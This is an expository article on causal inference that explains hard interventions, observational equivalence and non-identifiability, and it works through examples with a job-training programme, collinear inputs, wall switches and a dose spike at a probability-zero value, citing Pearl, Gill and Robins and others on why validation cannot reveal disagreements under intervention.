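# Hard Interventions and Non-Identifiability: Why Models That Fit the Same Data Disagree When an Input Is Fixed

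## Setting an input, observing an input, and what data can identify

In statistics and causal inference, a hard intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. A health service that puts every patient on 20 milligrams of a drug makes a hard intervention on the dose. To forecast the result, an analyst usually fits a model to records of patients whose doctors chose their doses. Several models may fit those records equally well but give different forecasts of what would happen if everyone took 20 milligrams. If even unlimited records of the same kind could not show which forecast is right, the effect of the fixed dose is non-identifiable.

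### What regression estimates

Regression is the prediction of an outcome Y from an input X (or from several inputs together). The usual measure of a prediction rule g is its expected squared error, E[(Y − g(X))²]. The rule that makes this error smallest is the conditional mean, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], which is the average outcome among cases where X happens to equal x. For any other rule the error splits into two parts:

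E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − g(X))²]

The first part is scatter that no rule based on X can remove. The second is the squared gap between g and the conditional mean, averaged over the values of X, with each value weighted by how often it occurs. A moderate gap at rare values of X therefore adds little to the error, and a gap at values that never occur adds nothing.

Analysts validate a fitted rule by holding back part of the data, fitting the rule to the rest, and measuring its error on the part they held back. Both parts come from the same source, so ordinary validation measures error only under the observational distribution, the joint distribution of the variables when nobody intervenes. This is the right check for a forecaster who will keep observing the same process, but a poor guide for someone about to change it. Pearl (2009) makes the general point in *Causal inference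 in statistics* that standard statistical methods work well while conditions stay the same, but a probability distribution does not determine how it would change if conditions did. The analyst has to add assumptions about which relationships would survive the change.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model expresses such assumptions as one assignment for each variable, giving the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and random noise. Peters, Bauer and Pfister (2020), in *Causal models for dynamical systems*, compare the assignments to lines in a computer program, and an intervention to replacing some of those lines.

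Most of what follows needs only an input X, an outcome Y and a hidden variable H that may influence both. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) model the outcome as Y := f(X) + noise, where the noise may depend on H. The causal function f gives the response of Y when somebody sets X.

A job-training programme gives the letters a meaning. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026), in *Causal Inference*, use one as their running example, because motivated people are both more likely to enrol and more likely to do well in the job market anyway. Let H be motivation, which nobody records, X the hours of training and Y later earnings, each measured from its average in arbitrary units. With invented numbers, the model might be

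H := W,  X := H + U,  Y := 2X + 3H + V

where W, U and V are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal function is f(x) = 2x, so one more unit of training raises earnings by 2.

People who chose X = 1 are more motivated than average. H and U contribute equally to X, so the average of H among these people is 0.5, and their average earnings are 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. In general, E[Y | X = x] = 3.5x. A regression on plentiful data will find this line, which is the best possible predictor of earnings from training hours as long as people keep choosing their own hours.

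Now suppose the government sets everyone's training at X = 1. The second assignment becomes X := 1 and the other two stay the same. Everyone trains for the same time, whatever their motivation, so the average of H is 0 and average earnings are 2. Pearl writes this operation as do(X = 1) and defines the distribution of Y under it as the distribution of Y in the altered model. In the example, E[Y | do(X = x)] = 2x, which is f(x). *Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* (2022) describes the difference between intervening and conditioning using the causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Intervening on X removes the arrows that point into X, while conditioning on X = x keeps the graph unchanged and selects the cases where X = x.

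Pearl gives a short proof that the two answers can coincide. The outcome can be written as Y = f_Y(X, N), where N is everything other than X that affects Y. Among cases with X = x, the average of Y is E[f_Y(x, N) | X = x]. If N is independent of X, this equals E[f_Y(x, N)], which is the average under do(X = x). In the training example, N contains H, which also helps determine X, so the independence assumption fails.

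The construction assumes that one assignment can be replaced without changing the others, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy. They note that real systems can violate it. Administering a treatment, for example, may change how patients behave or report their symptoms. In the training example, conscripts might learn less per hour than volunteers did, in which case f itself would change when the government intervened. Such a violation would add to the difficulties below, which arise even when autonomy holds.

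### Hard and soft interventions

Fixing X at a constant is one way to intervene on it. A programme could also add an hour to whatever each person would have done, or assign hours by lottery. The table compares these policies in the training example, with each set so that average training is 1.

| | Training hours X | Average H | Average Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe people with X = 1 | 1, by their own choice | 0.5 | 3.5 |
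| Fix X at 1 for everyone | 1 for everyone | 0 | 2 |
| Add 1 to everyone's X | Still random, and still higher for the motivated | 0 | 2 |
| Draw X by lottery with mean 1 | Random and unrelated to motivation | 0 | 2 |

The last three averages agree only because f is a straight line. If f(x) were x², fixing X at 1 would make the average of f(X) equal to 1, while adding 1 to everyone's hours would make it 3, because X would keep its natural variance of 2. The results can differ because a shift or a lottery averages f over a range of values, while a hard intervention depends on f at a single point.

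*Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives a perfect gene knockout as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as an example of a soft one. Silencing changes the distribution of the gene's activity but leaves its dependence on its own causes in place. The two kinds of intervention also require different calculations when several variables influence one another. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) models effort as an additive shift, which passes through the original system of equations. A hard intervention would cut the links into the variables it fixes, so the analyst would have to recalculate how effects travel through the remaining system.

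Papers define "hard intervention" differently. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) calls an intervention hard if it breaks the influence of X's causes on X, even if X stays random afterwards, so a lottery would qualify. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) uses the term for the case where X is set to a constant, without noise, and also lists a family of softer policies. From here on, "hard" has this narrower meaning, and "soft" means any change to how X arises that leaves X random, including a lottery.

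### Support and null sets

Whether data can inform a forecast at a chosen value depends on where the data lie. The support of X is the smallest closed set that contains X with probability one. Every neighbourhood of a point in the support has positive probability, so a large enough sample will contain cases within any chosen distance of that point. A null set is a set of values with probability zero under the observational distribution.

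A value can have probability zero and still lie inside the support. Take an input that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Its support is the interval from 0 to 10, endpoints included. The single values 4 and 12 are both null sets, because a continuous variable has probability zero of equaling any one number exactly, but 4 lies inside the support with data close to it on both sides, while 12 lies outside with no data near it. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) gives an extreme example of a value outside the support. An experimenter may learn how an outcome varies over all the temperatures at which the experiment can run, but have no observation at a million degrees.

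With two or more inputs, the support is a set of combinations of input values. Each input may take all its usual values even though whole regions of combinations never occur.

### Observational equivalence and identification

Two models are observationally equivalent if they imply exactly the same observational distribution. When only X and Y are recorded, the training model is observationally equivalent to a second model that omits motivation. The second model draws X from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 and sets Y := 3.5X + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 5.5 and independent of X. Under do(X = 1), however, average earnings are 2 in the training model and 3.5 in the second model.

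A quantity Q is identified under a set of assumptions if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent models that satisfy them. In Pearl's notation, P(M₁) = P(M₂) implies Q(M₁) = Q(M₂) for any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy the assumptions, where P is the distribution of the observed variables. In the example, average earnings among people who chose X = 1 are identified, but average earnings under do(X = 1) are not. The latter would become identified if the analyst could rule out hidden motivation on grounds other than the data. As Lewbel insists, identification always depends on assumptions, even in a purely experimental setting.

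Peters and colleagues call models "interventionally equivalent" only if they agree on both the observational distribution and the intervention distributions. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) gives an example of two models that agree without intervention, under every hard intervention on one variable, and when a second variable is fixed at 1. The models are still not interventionally equivalent, which shows that agreement at one fixed value does not guarantee agreement at another.

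Models that fit the same data can disagree about an intervention even without hidden variables or noise. For example, a room might have a lamp and two wall switches, joined by a bar so that they always move together. The record would contain only cases where both switches are up and the lamp is on, or both are down and the lamp is off. The lamp might be controlled by the left switch alone or the right switch alone, or it might need both switches up, or just either one. All four wirings fit the record perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. But if someone detaches the left switch from the bar and holds it up while the right one stays down, the lamp will be on if the left switch alone controls it or if either switch is enough, and off under the other two wirings.

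The same thing happens in a linear regression. Suppose brightness is bL + cR, where L and R equal 1 when the left and right switches are up and 0 when they are down. Since L = R in every record, the data fix the sum b + c at 1 but don't determine b and c individually. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) all predict perfectly, both on the training data and on any held-back data from the same stairwell. Lewbel lists perfect collinearity among the common reasons why identification fails, and notes that the same problem occurs in regressions with no fixed functional form whenever one input is a function of another. A fitting routine may still return an answer. One standard method picks the shortest vector of coefficients that fits, here b = c = ½, and its output may not show that the even split came from the method rather than from how the lamp works.

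The record does identify the effect of moving both switches together. Even when a model is not identified, some of its predictions usually are. The only questions left open are those on which the models that fit the record disagree.

### Why more data of the same kind do not help

Suppose the light meter's noise has a standard deviation of 1, and half the records have the switches up. An estimate of b + c from n records then has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.2 for a hundred records and 0.02 for ten thousand. This sampling error shrinks towards zero as n grows. More records do not reduce the uncertainty about b alone, because that uncertainty does not come from having too few records.

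Economists encountered this difference early. Lewbel traces the textbook case to Philip Wright, who pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve. Each recorded price and quantity was a point where supply and demand met, and because demand was the curve that had moved, the points traced out supply. More years of the same records would have made the estimate of the supply curve more precise, but a seller who meant to fix the price would have learned very little from them about how buyers would respond. *A general theory of identification* (2020) credits Tjalling Koopmans with coining the word "identifiability" in 1949 to distinguish such problems from those caused by finite samples. Koopmans imagined that the full distribution of the observations was already known and asked what would still be in doubt.

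If a fifth of the people in a survey do not reply, and 60 per cent of those who do reply have jobs, the employment rate for the whole group could be anything from 48 to 68 per cent. Surveying a million people instead of a thousand does not narrow this range if a fifth still do not reply and nobody knows why. The rate is partially identified, which means that data and assumptions confine it to a range rather than a single number. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) also uses missing outcomes as its first example.

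According to *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022), the remedies are stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. For the lamp, either a wiring diagram or two new observations would be enough. One observation would have only the left switch up and the other only the right, and together they would distinguish all four wirings.

Fixing an input can reveal a hidden disagreement between models in three ways. First, the chosen value may have probability zero even though it lies well inside the support, like the exact value 4 above. Two prediction rules that differ only there have the same expected squared error, and Christiansen and colleagues remark that this seemingly technical point becomes important once a hard intervention sets X to a fixed value. Second, the value or combination of values may never occur in the data, like one switch up and the other down. Third, a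 hidden common cause, like motivation in the training programme, may have shaped the relationship between input and outcome, so the forecast can be wrong even at values with many observations.

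## How fixing an input moves probability and magnifies small disagreements

An intervention on an input changes how often each input value occurs, and therefore how much each error in a fitted rule matters. Two rules that differ only at rare input values are almost interchangeable while those values stay rare, but an intervention can make those values common. To isolate this effect, suppose for now that there is no hidden common cause. Then the conditional mean is the causal function f, and Y = f(X) + noise, where the noise is independent of the inputs before and after the intervention.

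### The weight on a disagreement

Let P be the observational distribution of the inputs and Q their distribution under the intervention. Before the intervention, a rival rule g has an excess squared error, beyond the noise, of E_P[(f − g)²]. The intervention changes neither f nor the noise, so the excess error afterward is E_Q[(f − g)²]. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) uses the same set-up. "Covariate shift" is the usual name for a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the response to them unchanged.

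Suppose doses above 15 milligrams make up 2 per cent of a clinic's records, and f and g differ by 1 at those doses and agree at all others. The excess error of g is 0.02. If a new policy puts 40 per cent of patients on such doses, the excess error rises to 0.40, twenty times as large, although f and g have not changed.

The general relation takes two steps. If P and Q have densities p and q, then

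E_Q[(f − g)²] = ∫ (f − g)² q dx = ∫ (f − g)² (q/p) p dx = E_P[(q/p)(f − g)²]

The density ratio q/p, written dQ/dP in general, is how much more probability the intervention gives a region than the observational distribution did. Putting its largest value in place of the ratio can only raise the average, so

E_Q[(f − g)²] ≤ sup(dQ/dP) · E_P[(f − g)²]

In the clinic, the ratio is 0.40/0.02 = 20 at the high doses (if the policy keeps their relative frequencies the same) and about 0.6 elsewhere. The excess reaches the bound because f and g disagree only at the high doses, where the ratio is largest. If they had differed only at the low doses, the policy would have reduced the excess.

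Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, use the largest ratio, B, to measure how hard a shift is. They prove that when B is finite, a standard smoothing method comes within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable error, provided the analyst smooths less as B grows. They also cover a weaker condition, in which the ratio may be unbounded but its square has a finite average under P. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) shows that if an unbounded ratio grows no faster than a polynomial rate, the excess errors under the two distributions differ only by a factor built from logarithms.

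A hard intervention on a continuous input is worse than any of these cases. If the input is again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and a policy assigns everyone a random value in a window of width w around 4, the density ratio inside the window is 10/w. That is 10 for a width of 1 and 1,000 for a width of 0.01. The ratio grows without limit as the window narrows toward do(X = 4), and at do(X = 4) itself no ratio exists. A finite bound B would require Q(A) ≤ B · P(A) for every set A, but for the set containing only 4, this becomes 1 ≤ B · 0, which is impossible. The weaker conditions don't help, since they also require the ratio to exist.

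The inequality then no longer limits how much f and g can disagree at 4, but the disagreement need not be large. With a single input, smoothness often keeps it small, as the discussion of probability-zero values will show. With two inputs, however, even straight-line rules can disagree badly.

### Two inputs that move together

Let U and Z be independent standard normal variables, and let the model be

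X₁ := U,  X₂ := U + 0.1Z,  Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise

where the noise has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. The analyst records X₁, X₂ and Y. The inputs share the cause U, so X₂ follows X₁ closely and the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

The causal function is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂. A rival function, g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁, replaces X₂ with a second copy of X₁. The two functions differ by X₂ − X₁ = 0.1Z, which adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error of g on observational data, making it 1.01, compared with 1 for f.

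Under do(X₁ = 3), the first assignment becomes X₁ := 3. The second still depends on U, so X₂ keeps its mean of 0 and its variance of 1.01. The rules now differ by X₂ − 3, and the excess is

E[(X₂ − 3)²] = 1.01 + 3² = 10.01

which is 1,001 times the excess on observed data. The average of Y is 3, while g predicts 6 for everyone. A third rule, 2x₂, fits the observational data exactly as well as g does and predicts an average of 0.

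The table gives the excess error of 2x₁ for some other policies in the same model.

| Policy | Excess error of 2x₁ | Multiple of the observed excess |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | 0.01 | 1 |
| Add 0.1 to everyone's X₁ | 0.02 | 2 |
| Fix X₁ at 0 | 1.01 | 101 |
| Draw X₁ by lottery from its usual distribution | 2.01 | 201 |
| Fix X₁ at 3 | 10.01 | 1,001 |
| Fix both inputs at 3 | 0 | 0 |

The value 3 is unusual for X₁, but that only partly explains why the excess grows. Fixing X₁ at 0, the middle of its distribution, still multiplies the excess by 101. The lottery multiplies it by 201 while leaving each input's own distribution unchanged. An analyst who checked only that each input stayed in its usual range would find nothing wrong with either policy. Fixing both inputs at 3 is a more drastic intervention than fixing one, but it is harmless here because it keeps them equal.

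The harmful policies create an unusual combination of inputs. After do(X₁ = 3), the gap between the inputs is typically around 3, or thirty of its usual standard deviations. A gap that large has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹⁷ in the observational distribution. The combination is technically inside the support, because normal variables are unbounded, but no observational dataset will ever contain it.

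### Whether the other input follows

Suppose the second assignment is instead X₂ := X₁ + 0.1Z, so that X₁ causes X₂. Since X₁ equals U when nobody intervenes, the observational distribution is the same as before, and so is f. But do(X₁ = 3) now also changes X₂, to 3 + 0.1Z. The two rules differ by 0.1Z, the excess of g stays at 0.01, and the average of Y is 6, as g predicts.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) uses the general rule that fixing a variable affects only its descendants, the variables downstream of it in the causal graph. The two models respond differently because X₂ is a descendant of X₁ only in the second. The relations among the inputs therefore determine whether an intervention moves probability out of the region where the data lie. An analyst who knew f perfectly still could not tell whether g is a safe substitute for it, even with the records,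 because the two models are observationally equivalent.

The result also depends on which input the analyst fixes. In the second model, do(X₂ = 3) does not change X₁, because X₁ is a cause of X₂, not an effect. The rules then differ by 3 − U, and the excess is 10.

*Collinearity* (Dormann, Elith and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from ecology. Suppose plant growth depends only on rainfall, but warm places tend to be dry. A regression may attribute some of the growth to temperature and still predict growth well across existing sites. It will then wrongly predict a change in growth for a climate scenario in which temperature rises and rainfall stays the same. The same regression could give a good forecast if warming also reduced rainfall in the usual proportion.

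### From nearly equal inputs to equal ones

If we replace the 0.1 in the first model, where U causes both inputs, with a number s, the excess error of g is s² on observational data and 10 + s² under do(X₁ = 3). The intervention therefore multiplies the excess error by 1 + 10/s², which is 100,001 when s = 0.01.

When s = 0, the inputs are equal in every record, so every rule of the form b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ + b₂ = 2, including x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂, makes the same predictions on all observational data. No amount of such data can distinguish these rules, but the excess error of g under do(X₁ = 3) is still 10.

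For any s above 0, f is the only linear rule with no excess error. Its coefficients are therefore identified if the analyst knows that f is linear, but estimates of them may be very imprecise. In a least-squares fit to n records, the standard error of the sum b₁ + b₂ is about 1/√n, while that of b₁ alone is about 1/(s√n). With s = 0.1 and a hundred records, these are 0.1 and 1. The estimated coefficients will add up to roughly 2, but the estimate for X₁, whose true coefficient is 1, could easily be 0 or 2. Reducing its standard error to 0.1 takes about ten thousand records, or about a million if s is 0.01.

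The least-squares fit therefore has an expected excess error of about 2/n on new observational data and about 1,010/n under do(X₁ = 3). With 100 records, these errors are about 0.02 and 10.1. Even with the correct form of model and an unbiased method, an analyst would do about as badly under the intervention, on average, as one who used 2x₁.

*Nonparametric Variable Selection, Clustering and Prediction for High-Dimensional Regression* (2014) calls such inputs "weakly identifiable". When two inputs are highly correlated, the data are almost equally likely under a model in which neither has any effect and one in which their coefficients are equal and opposite. In the example, raising b₁ by c and lowering b₂ by c adds only c²s² to the squared error.

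When one input is an exact linear function of another, like age and date of birth, Dormann and colleagues recommend leaving one out. This is sound advice for prediction on the same kind of data. But if someone could set one input without the other, dropping X₂ would mean choosing 2x₁ over all the other rules that fit, for reasons unrelated to the effect of X₁.

The predictions at a point such as (3, 0) also depend on the assumption of linearity. The records lie in a narrow band around the line x₁ = x₂, and only that assumption justifies using the fitted slopes outside the band. If the band had sharp edges, the point would lie outside the support. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) explain in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* that the data do not identify the conditional mean there without a further assumption about how the function continues.

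### Why validation does not reveal the disagreement

On held-out records from the example with s = 0.1, the expected squared errors of f and g are 1 and 1.01. R², the share of the variance of Y that a rule accounts for, is 0.800 for f and 0.798 for g. With a hundred held-out records, g would have the lower error by chance about 31 per cent of the time. With ten thousand, f would almost always have the lower error, but only by about 1 per cent, and many analysts would reasonably accept that difference to use the simpler rule. A difference of 0.01 gives no indication that it would become 10.01 under an intervention. When the inputs are exactly equal, the two errors are the same.

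Cross-validation splits the records into several groups, fits the rule to all but one, tests it on the group left out, repeats this for each group, and averages the results. Like a single held-out test, it estimates error only under P. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that for least-squares regression it is better understood as estimating the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same distribution, rather than the error of the model in hand, as many users suppose. Their proof uses the fact that, in a linear model with normal noise and given the inputs, the cross-validation score is independent of the fitted coefficients. The score therefore can't show whether chance has pushed a fit towards 2x₁.

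*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a fitting procedure underspecified if it could return many different rules with similar held-out error. One of its examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only this difference. A β of 0.5 per day with D of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.35 with D of 20 days. Measures that lowered β to 0.2 would stop the growth in the first case but leave it at 0.15 per day in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits that match the early data identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

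D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in real genetic data. Many genetic variants are nearly collinear, so analysts usually group them and keep one variant from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each with a different choice of variants. The predictors performed about equally well on held-out British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. The experiment changed the population and did not intervene on an input, but it tests the same assumption, that predictors with equal validation scores are interchangeable.

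An analyst who knows the density ratio can sometimes correct the validation score. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the error under Q equals a weighted error under P, with each record weighted by dQ/dP. In the clinic, each high-dose record would count twenty times. The corrected score would be noisy, because 2 per cent of the records would carry 40 per cent of the weight. Ma and colleagues point out that reweighting removes bias but raises variance. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) extends its evaluation method to shifted inputs only under the assumption that the ratio is bounded.

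Under do(X₁ = 3) there are no records to reweight, because none has X₁ exactly equal to 3. Using records with X₁ close to 3 doesn't help, because selecting them conditions on X₁ instead of intervening on it. In those records X₂ is also close to 3, where f and g agree.

In the example, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of about 0.995, so an analyst can see from the input data alone that their separate effects will be hard to estimate. But the correlation is the same whether or not X₂ would change when an intervention changes X₁, so the analyst can't tell from it whether this difficulty matters for a given intervention.

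### Would a better fit or more data help?

When the inputs in the example are nearly collinear, g fits slightly worse than f, and an analyst who knew that f was linear could recover it from enough ordinary records. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that finding the best predictor may not require any reweighting if the response to the inputs stays the same and the model is correctly specified. But the records cannot confirm that f stays linear outside the narrow band where they lie. When the inputs are exactly equal, every rival already has the lowest possible error, so improving the fit cannot distinguish f from the others.

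When data are limited and several rules fit about equally well, the one chosen depends heavily on the fitting method. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which affected the outcome. Random forests, which average many decision trees, attributed the largest false effect to the other input. Penalised regression and boosted trees attributed smaller false effects to it, and a plain neural network was almost unbiased. Training the network with dropout, a common technique for improving predictions on new data, produced similar biases.

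A model that fits observational data better can even predict worse under an intervention. In another simulation, Pichler and Hartig trained models to predict lung cancer in an observational study and then used them in a randomised trial. Models that used lung volume as well as smoking and diet predicted better in the observational study, so someone choosing by validation score would have picked them. In the trial, they did worse than models that left out lung volume, because including it had distorted the estimated effect of smoking.

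Dormann and colleagues tested how much the choice of method helps by comparing 23 approaches on 4,000 simulated data sets with 21 inputs each. Most methods predicted well when the test data had the same collinearity as the training data, however strong it was, and modest changes in its strength did little harm. When the test inputs were independent of one another, errors rose substantially and varied much more, especially after training on strongly collinear data. Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, and discarding highly correlated inputs both performed relatively well, but every approach lost accuracy. *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (2021) notes that it did not test this kind of change, because its development and validation data had the same collinearity.

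Tuning a model more carefully has the same limit. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tuned eight methods for producing prediction intervals on seven engineering data sets and tested whether improvements in validation carried over to new data. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 on new data of the same kind and 0.40 when the test data overlapped with the training data but was skewed towards one end. It was 0.04 under what they call a "hard shift", where the test conditions lay beyond the training range or in a new regime, such as an engine fault absent from the training data. A hard shift differs from a hard intervention, but both put probability where validation data give little information about the error.

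Records in which the inputs vary separately are far more informative than more ordinary records. With s = 0.1, a hundred cases in which X₁ is set by a random draw from its usual distribution determine its coefficient about as precisely as ten thousand ordinary cases.

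## Fixing an input to a value that has probability zero

Two models that fit the same data equally well can disagree by any amount about the output when an input is fixed at a value in the middle of those data. This can happen even with a single continuous input, no hidden common cause, and no second input that varies with the first.

### A spike at one dose

Suppose a clinic's doses X, as fractions of the maximum dose, are uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome is Y := f(X) + noise, where f(x) = 2x and the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of X. A second model has the same noise and the same doses, but its causal function has a spike at 0.4:

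f̃(x) = 2x for x ≠ 0.4,  f̃(0.4) = 5.8

The two models give a patient different outcomes only when the dose is exactly 0.4, which happens with probability zero. Their joint distributions of X and Y are therefore identical, so the models are observationally equivalent. Under do(X = 0.4), however, the average outcome is 0.8 in the first model and 5.8 in the second. This difference could be 5,000 instead of 5, and the joint distributions would still be identical.

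The conditional mean doesn't settle the matter. For a continuous X, averaging Y over the cases with X = x gives zero divided by zero, and Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, accordingly leave probabilities undefined when they condition on a single event of probability zero. The usual way round this is to define the conditional mean as a whole function m, which must satisfy

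E[Y · 1(X ∈ A)] = E[m(X) · 1(X ∈ A)]

for every set A of input values, where 1(X ∈ A) equals 1 if X is in A and 0 otherwise. Changing m on a null set changes neither side, so many functions meet the requirement. Each is called a version of the conditional mean. Both f and f̃ are versions here, and E[Y | X = 0.4] has no definite value until somebody picks one.

The exceptional values can be common in practice. Chen (2026), in *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus*, takes X uniform between 0 and 1 and lets the outcome be a uniform draw between 0 and X if X is irrational, but X itself if X is rational. The rational numbers have probability zero, so "uniform between 0 and x" is a valid version of the conditional distribution at every x. But it gives the wrong answer to do(X = x) at every rational x above 0. Under do(X = 0.5), for example, the outcome is certain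 to be 0.5, while this version gives it an average of 0.25. Every finite decimal is rational, so if X were a drug dose, this version would be wrong at every positive dose a doctor could prescribe as a finite decimal.

### What a causal model adds at a single point

*A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) makes the effects of interventions part of the model's definition. Its "causal space" combines an ordinary probability distribution with a set of causal kernels. The kernel for X gives, for each value x, the distribution of the whole system when somebody sets X to x. A hard intervention that sets X to x uses the kernel at x, which is defined even if x has probability zero.

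They call X a "source" of another variable if the kernel for setting X is a version of that variable's observational conditional distribution given X. In one of their examples, altitude is a source of temperature, and setting a location's altitude to 1,000 metres gives an average temperature of 10 degrees. If we changed the kernel at exactly 1,000 metres so that the average there was 40 degrees, altitude would still be a source, because that exact altitude has probability zero. So even when X is a source, the observational distribution determines the effect of setting X only up to a null set.

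Randomisation has the same limitation. Park and colleagues prove that intervening on X makes it a source, whatever distribution the intervention gives it, and they connect this to the use of randomised trials as the gold standard. But the kernel is again only *a version* of the conditional distribution in the trial. If a trial draws doses uniformly between 0 and 1, the height of the spike at 0.4 remains as uncertain as it is from the clinic's records. Giving exactly 0.4 to a tenth of the patients would reveal the height, because 0.4 would then have positive probability.

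*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) treats two assignments in a structural causal model as equivalent if, for almost every value of the noise, they agree at all values of the other variables. A difference at a single value of X therefore makes them inequivalent, while a difference at a noise value of probability zero does not. This makes sense if people may set X but never the noise. By this definition, the models with and without the spike are different, even though no observational data can distinguish them.

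### Gill and Robins on continuous treatments

Gill and Robins (2001) encountered this problem in *Causal Inference for Complex Longitudinal Data* when they extended a theory of repeated treatment from discrete to continuous doses. In their main example, AIDS patients receive a dose of the drug AZT. Doctors later measure the oxygen in each patient's blood, choose a dose of a second drug, and eventually record whether the patient survives. A treatment plan g fixes the first dose and makes the second a function of the oxygen measurement. The theory is meant to give the distribution of Yᵍ, the outcome a patient would have had under the plan.

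With just one measurement L and one dose A, both discrete, the formula is

Pr(Yᵍ = y) = Σₗ Pr(Y = y | L = l, A = g(l)) · Pr(L = l)

It rests on three assumptions. Consistency means that patients who received the planned dose had the outcome Yᵍ that they would have had under the plan. Randomisation means that, given the recorded history, the dose did not depend on Yᵍ. Identifiability means that wherever the plan could have been applied, some patients received the planned dose.

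If doses vary continuously, the pairs (l, g(l)) form a curve, and a patient's measurement and dose have probability zero of falling on it. The formula uses the conditional distribution of Y only on that curve, where the distribution can be defined arbitrarily. Consistency also concerns only the curve, so redefining variables there could make it true or false. Copying the discrete proofs would yield what Gill and Robins call "true mathematical theorems that have no practical content whatsoever".

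Gill and Robins illustrate this with a dose A that is uniform between 0 and 1 and an outcome that is 0 for doses below ½ and 1 for doses above it. They construct two counterfactual outcomes for the plan "give everyone ½", one almost always 0 and the other almost always 1. Both satisfy the original consistency and randomisation assumptions. They conclude that nobody should ask what would happen at exactly ½. The question is reasonable at any other dose, because the outcome does not change abruptly there.

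Gill and Robins solve this by using continuous versions. A conditional distribution of Y given X = x is continuous if the average of every bounded continuous function of Y changes continuously with x. They prove that at most one continuous version exists on the support of X. If it exists, it is the limit of the distribution of Y among patients whose X lies within δ of x, as δ shrinks to zero. This limit is connected to data because every point in the support has data near it.

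The formula then has a unique value under two conditions, both of which concern only recorded variables. First, the conditional distributions of the outcome and of each new measurement, given the history so far, must have continuous versions on the support. Second, any history in the support must remain in it after the plan's next dose is added.

The unique value could still differ from the true distribution of Yᵍ. To prove that the two are equal, Gill and Robins also assume that Yᵍ has continuous conditional distributions given the recorded history, and they restate consistency and randomisation using continuous versions of the conditional distributions. Consistency now requires Y and Yᵍ to have the same continuous conditional distribution at every history that is in the support and follows the plan.

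In the clinic example, the restated consistency assumption rules out the spike. The records meet both uniqueness conditions whichever model is true, and the formula gives an average of 0.8 at dose 0.4. In the model with the spike, everyone's outcome under do(X = 0.4) is 5.8 plus noise, regardless of the dose they actually received. That outcome has a continuous conditional distribution and is independent of the actual dose, so randomisation holds. Consistency fails because the continuous version of the recorded outcome's conditional distribution has an average of 0.8 at dose 0.4 rather than 5.8.

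This failure can't be detected from the records. Gill and Robins show that whenever the recorded variables meet their continuity condition, one can construct counterfactual outcomes that satisfy the other assumptions about Yᵍ. They regard this as a virtue, since the assumptions put no hidden restriction on the data. It also means that continuity at a particular dose has to be justified by knowledge of how the treatment works.

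If the clinic rounds doses to the nearest 0.01, about 1 per cent of its records will show 0.40. The average outcome in those records is well defined, but it is an average over true doses from 0.395 to 0.405. Gill and Robins answer the objection that recorded data are always discrete by saying that grouping values makes sense only under some kind of continuity. The clinic needs that assumption to apply the average to a dose of exactly 0.4.

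### Why continuity removes the ambiguity

For average outcomes, uniqueness follows from continuity. If two continuous functions f and g are equal except on a null set of X, they are equal at every point in the support of X.

To prove this, suppose f and g differ by c > 0 at some point x₀ in the support. Since |f − g| is continuous, it stays above c/2 on some interval around x₀ (or a ball, if there are several inputs). That interval has positive probability because x₀ is in the support. So f and g differ on a set of positive probability, which contradicts the assumption that they are equal except on a null set.

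The argument requires both functions to be continuous. In the clinic example, f is continuous but f̃ is not. They differ by 5 at 0.4 but agree at every nearby dose, so there is no interval on which they differ. The argument also fails for two functions that are both 0 below ½ and 1 above it, if one is 0 at ½ and the other is 1.

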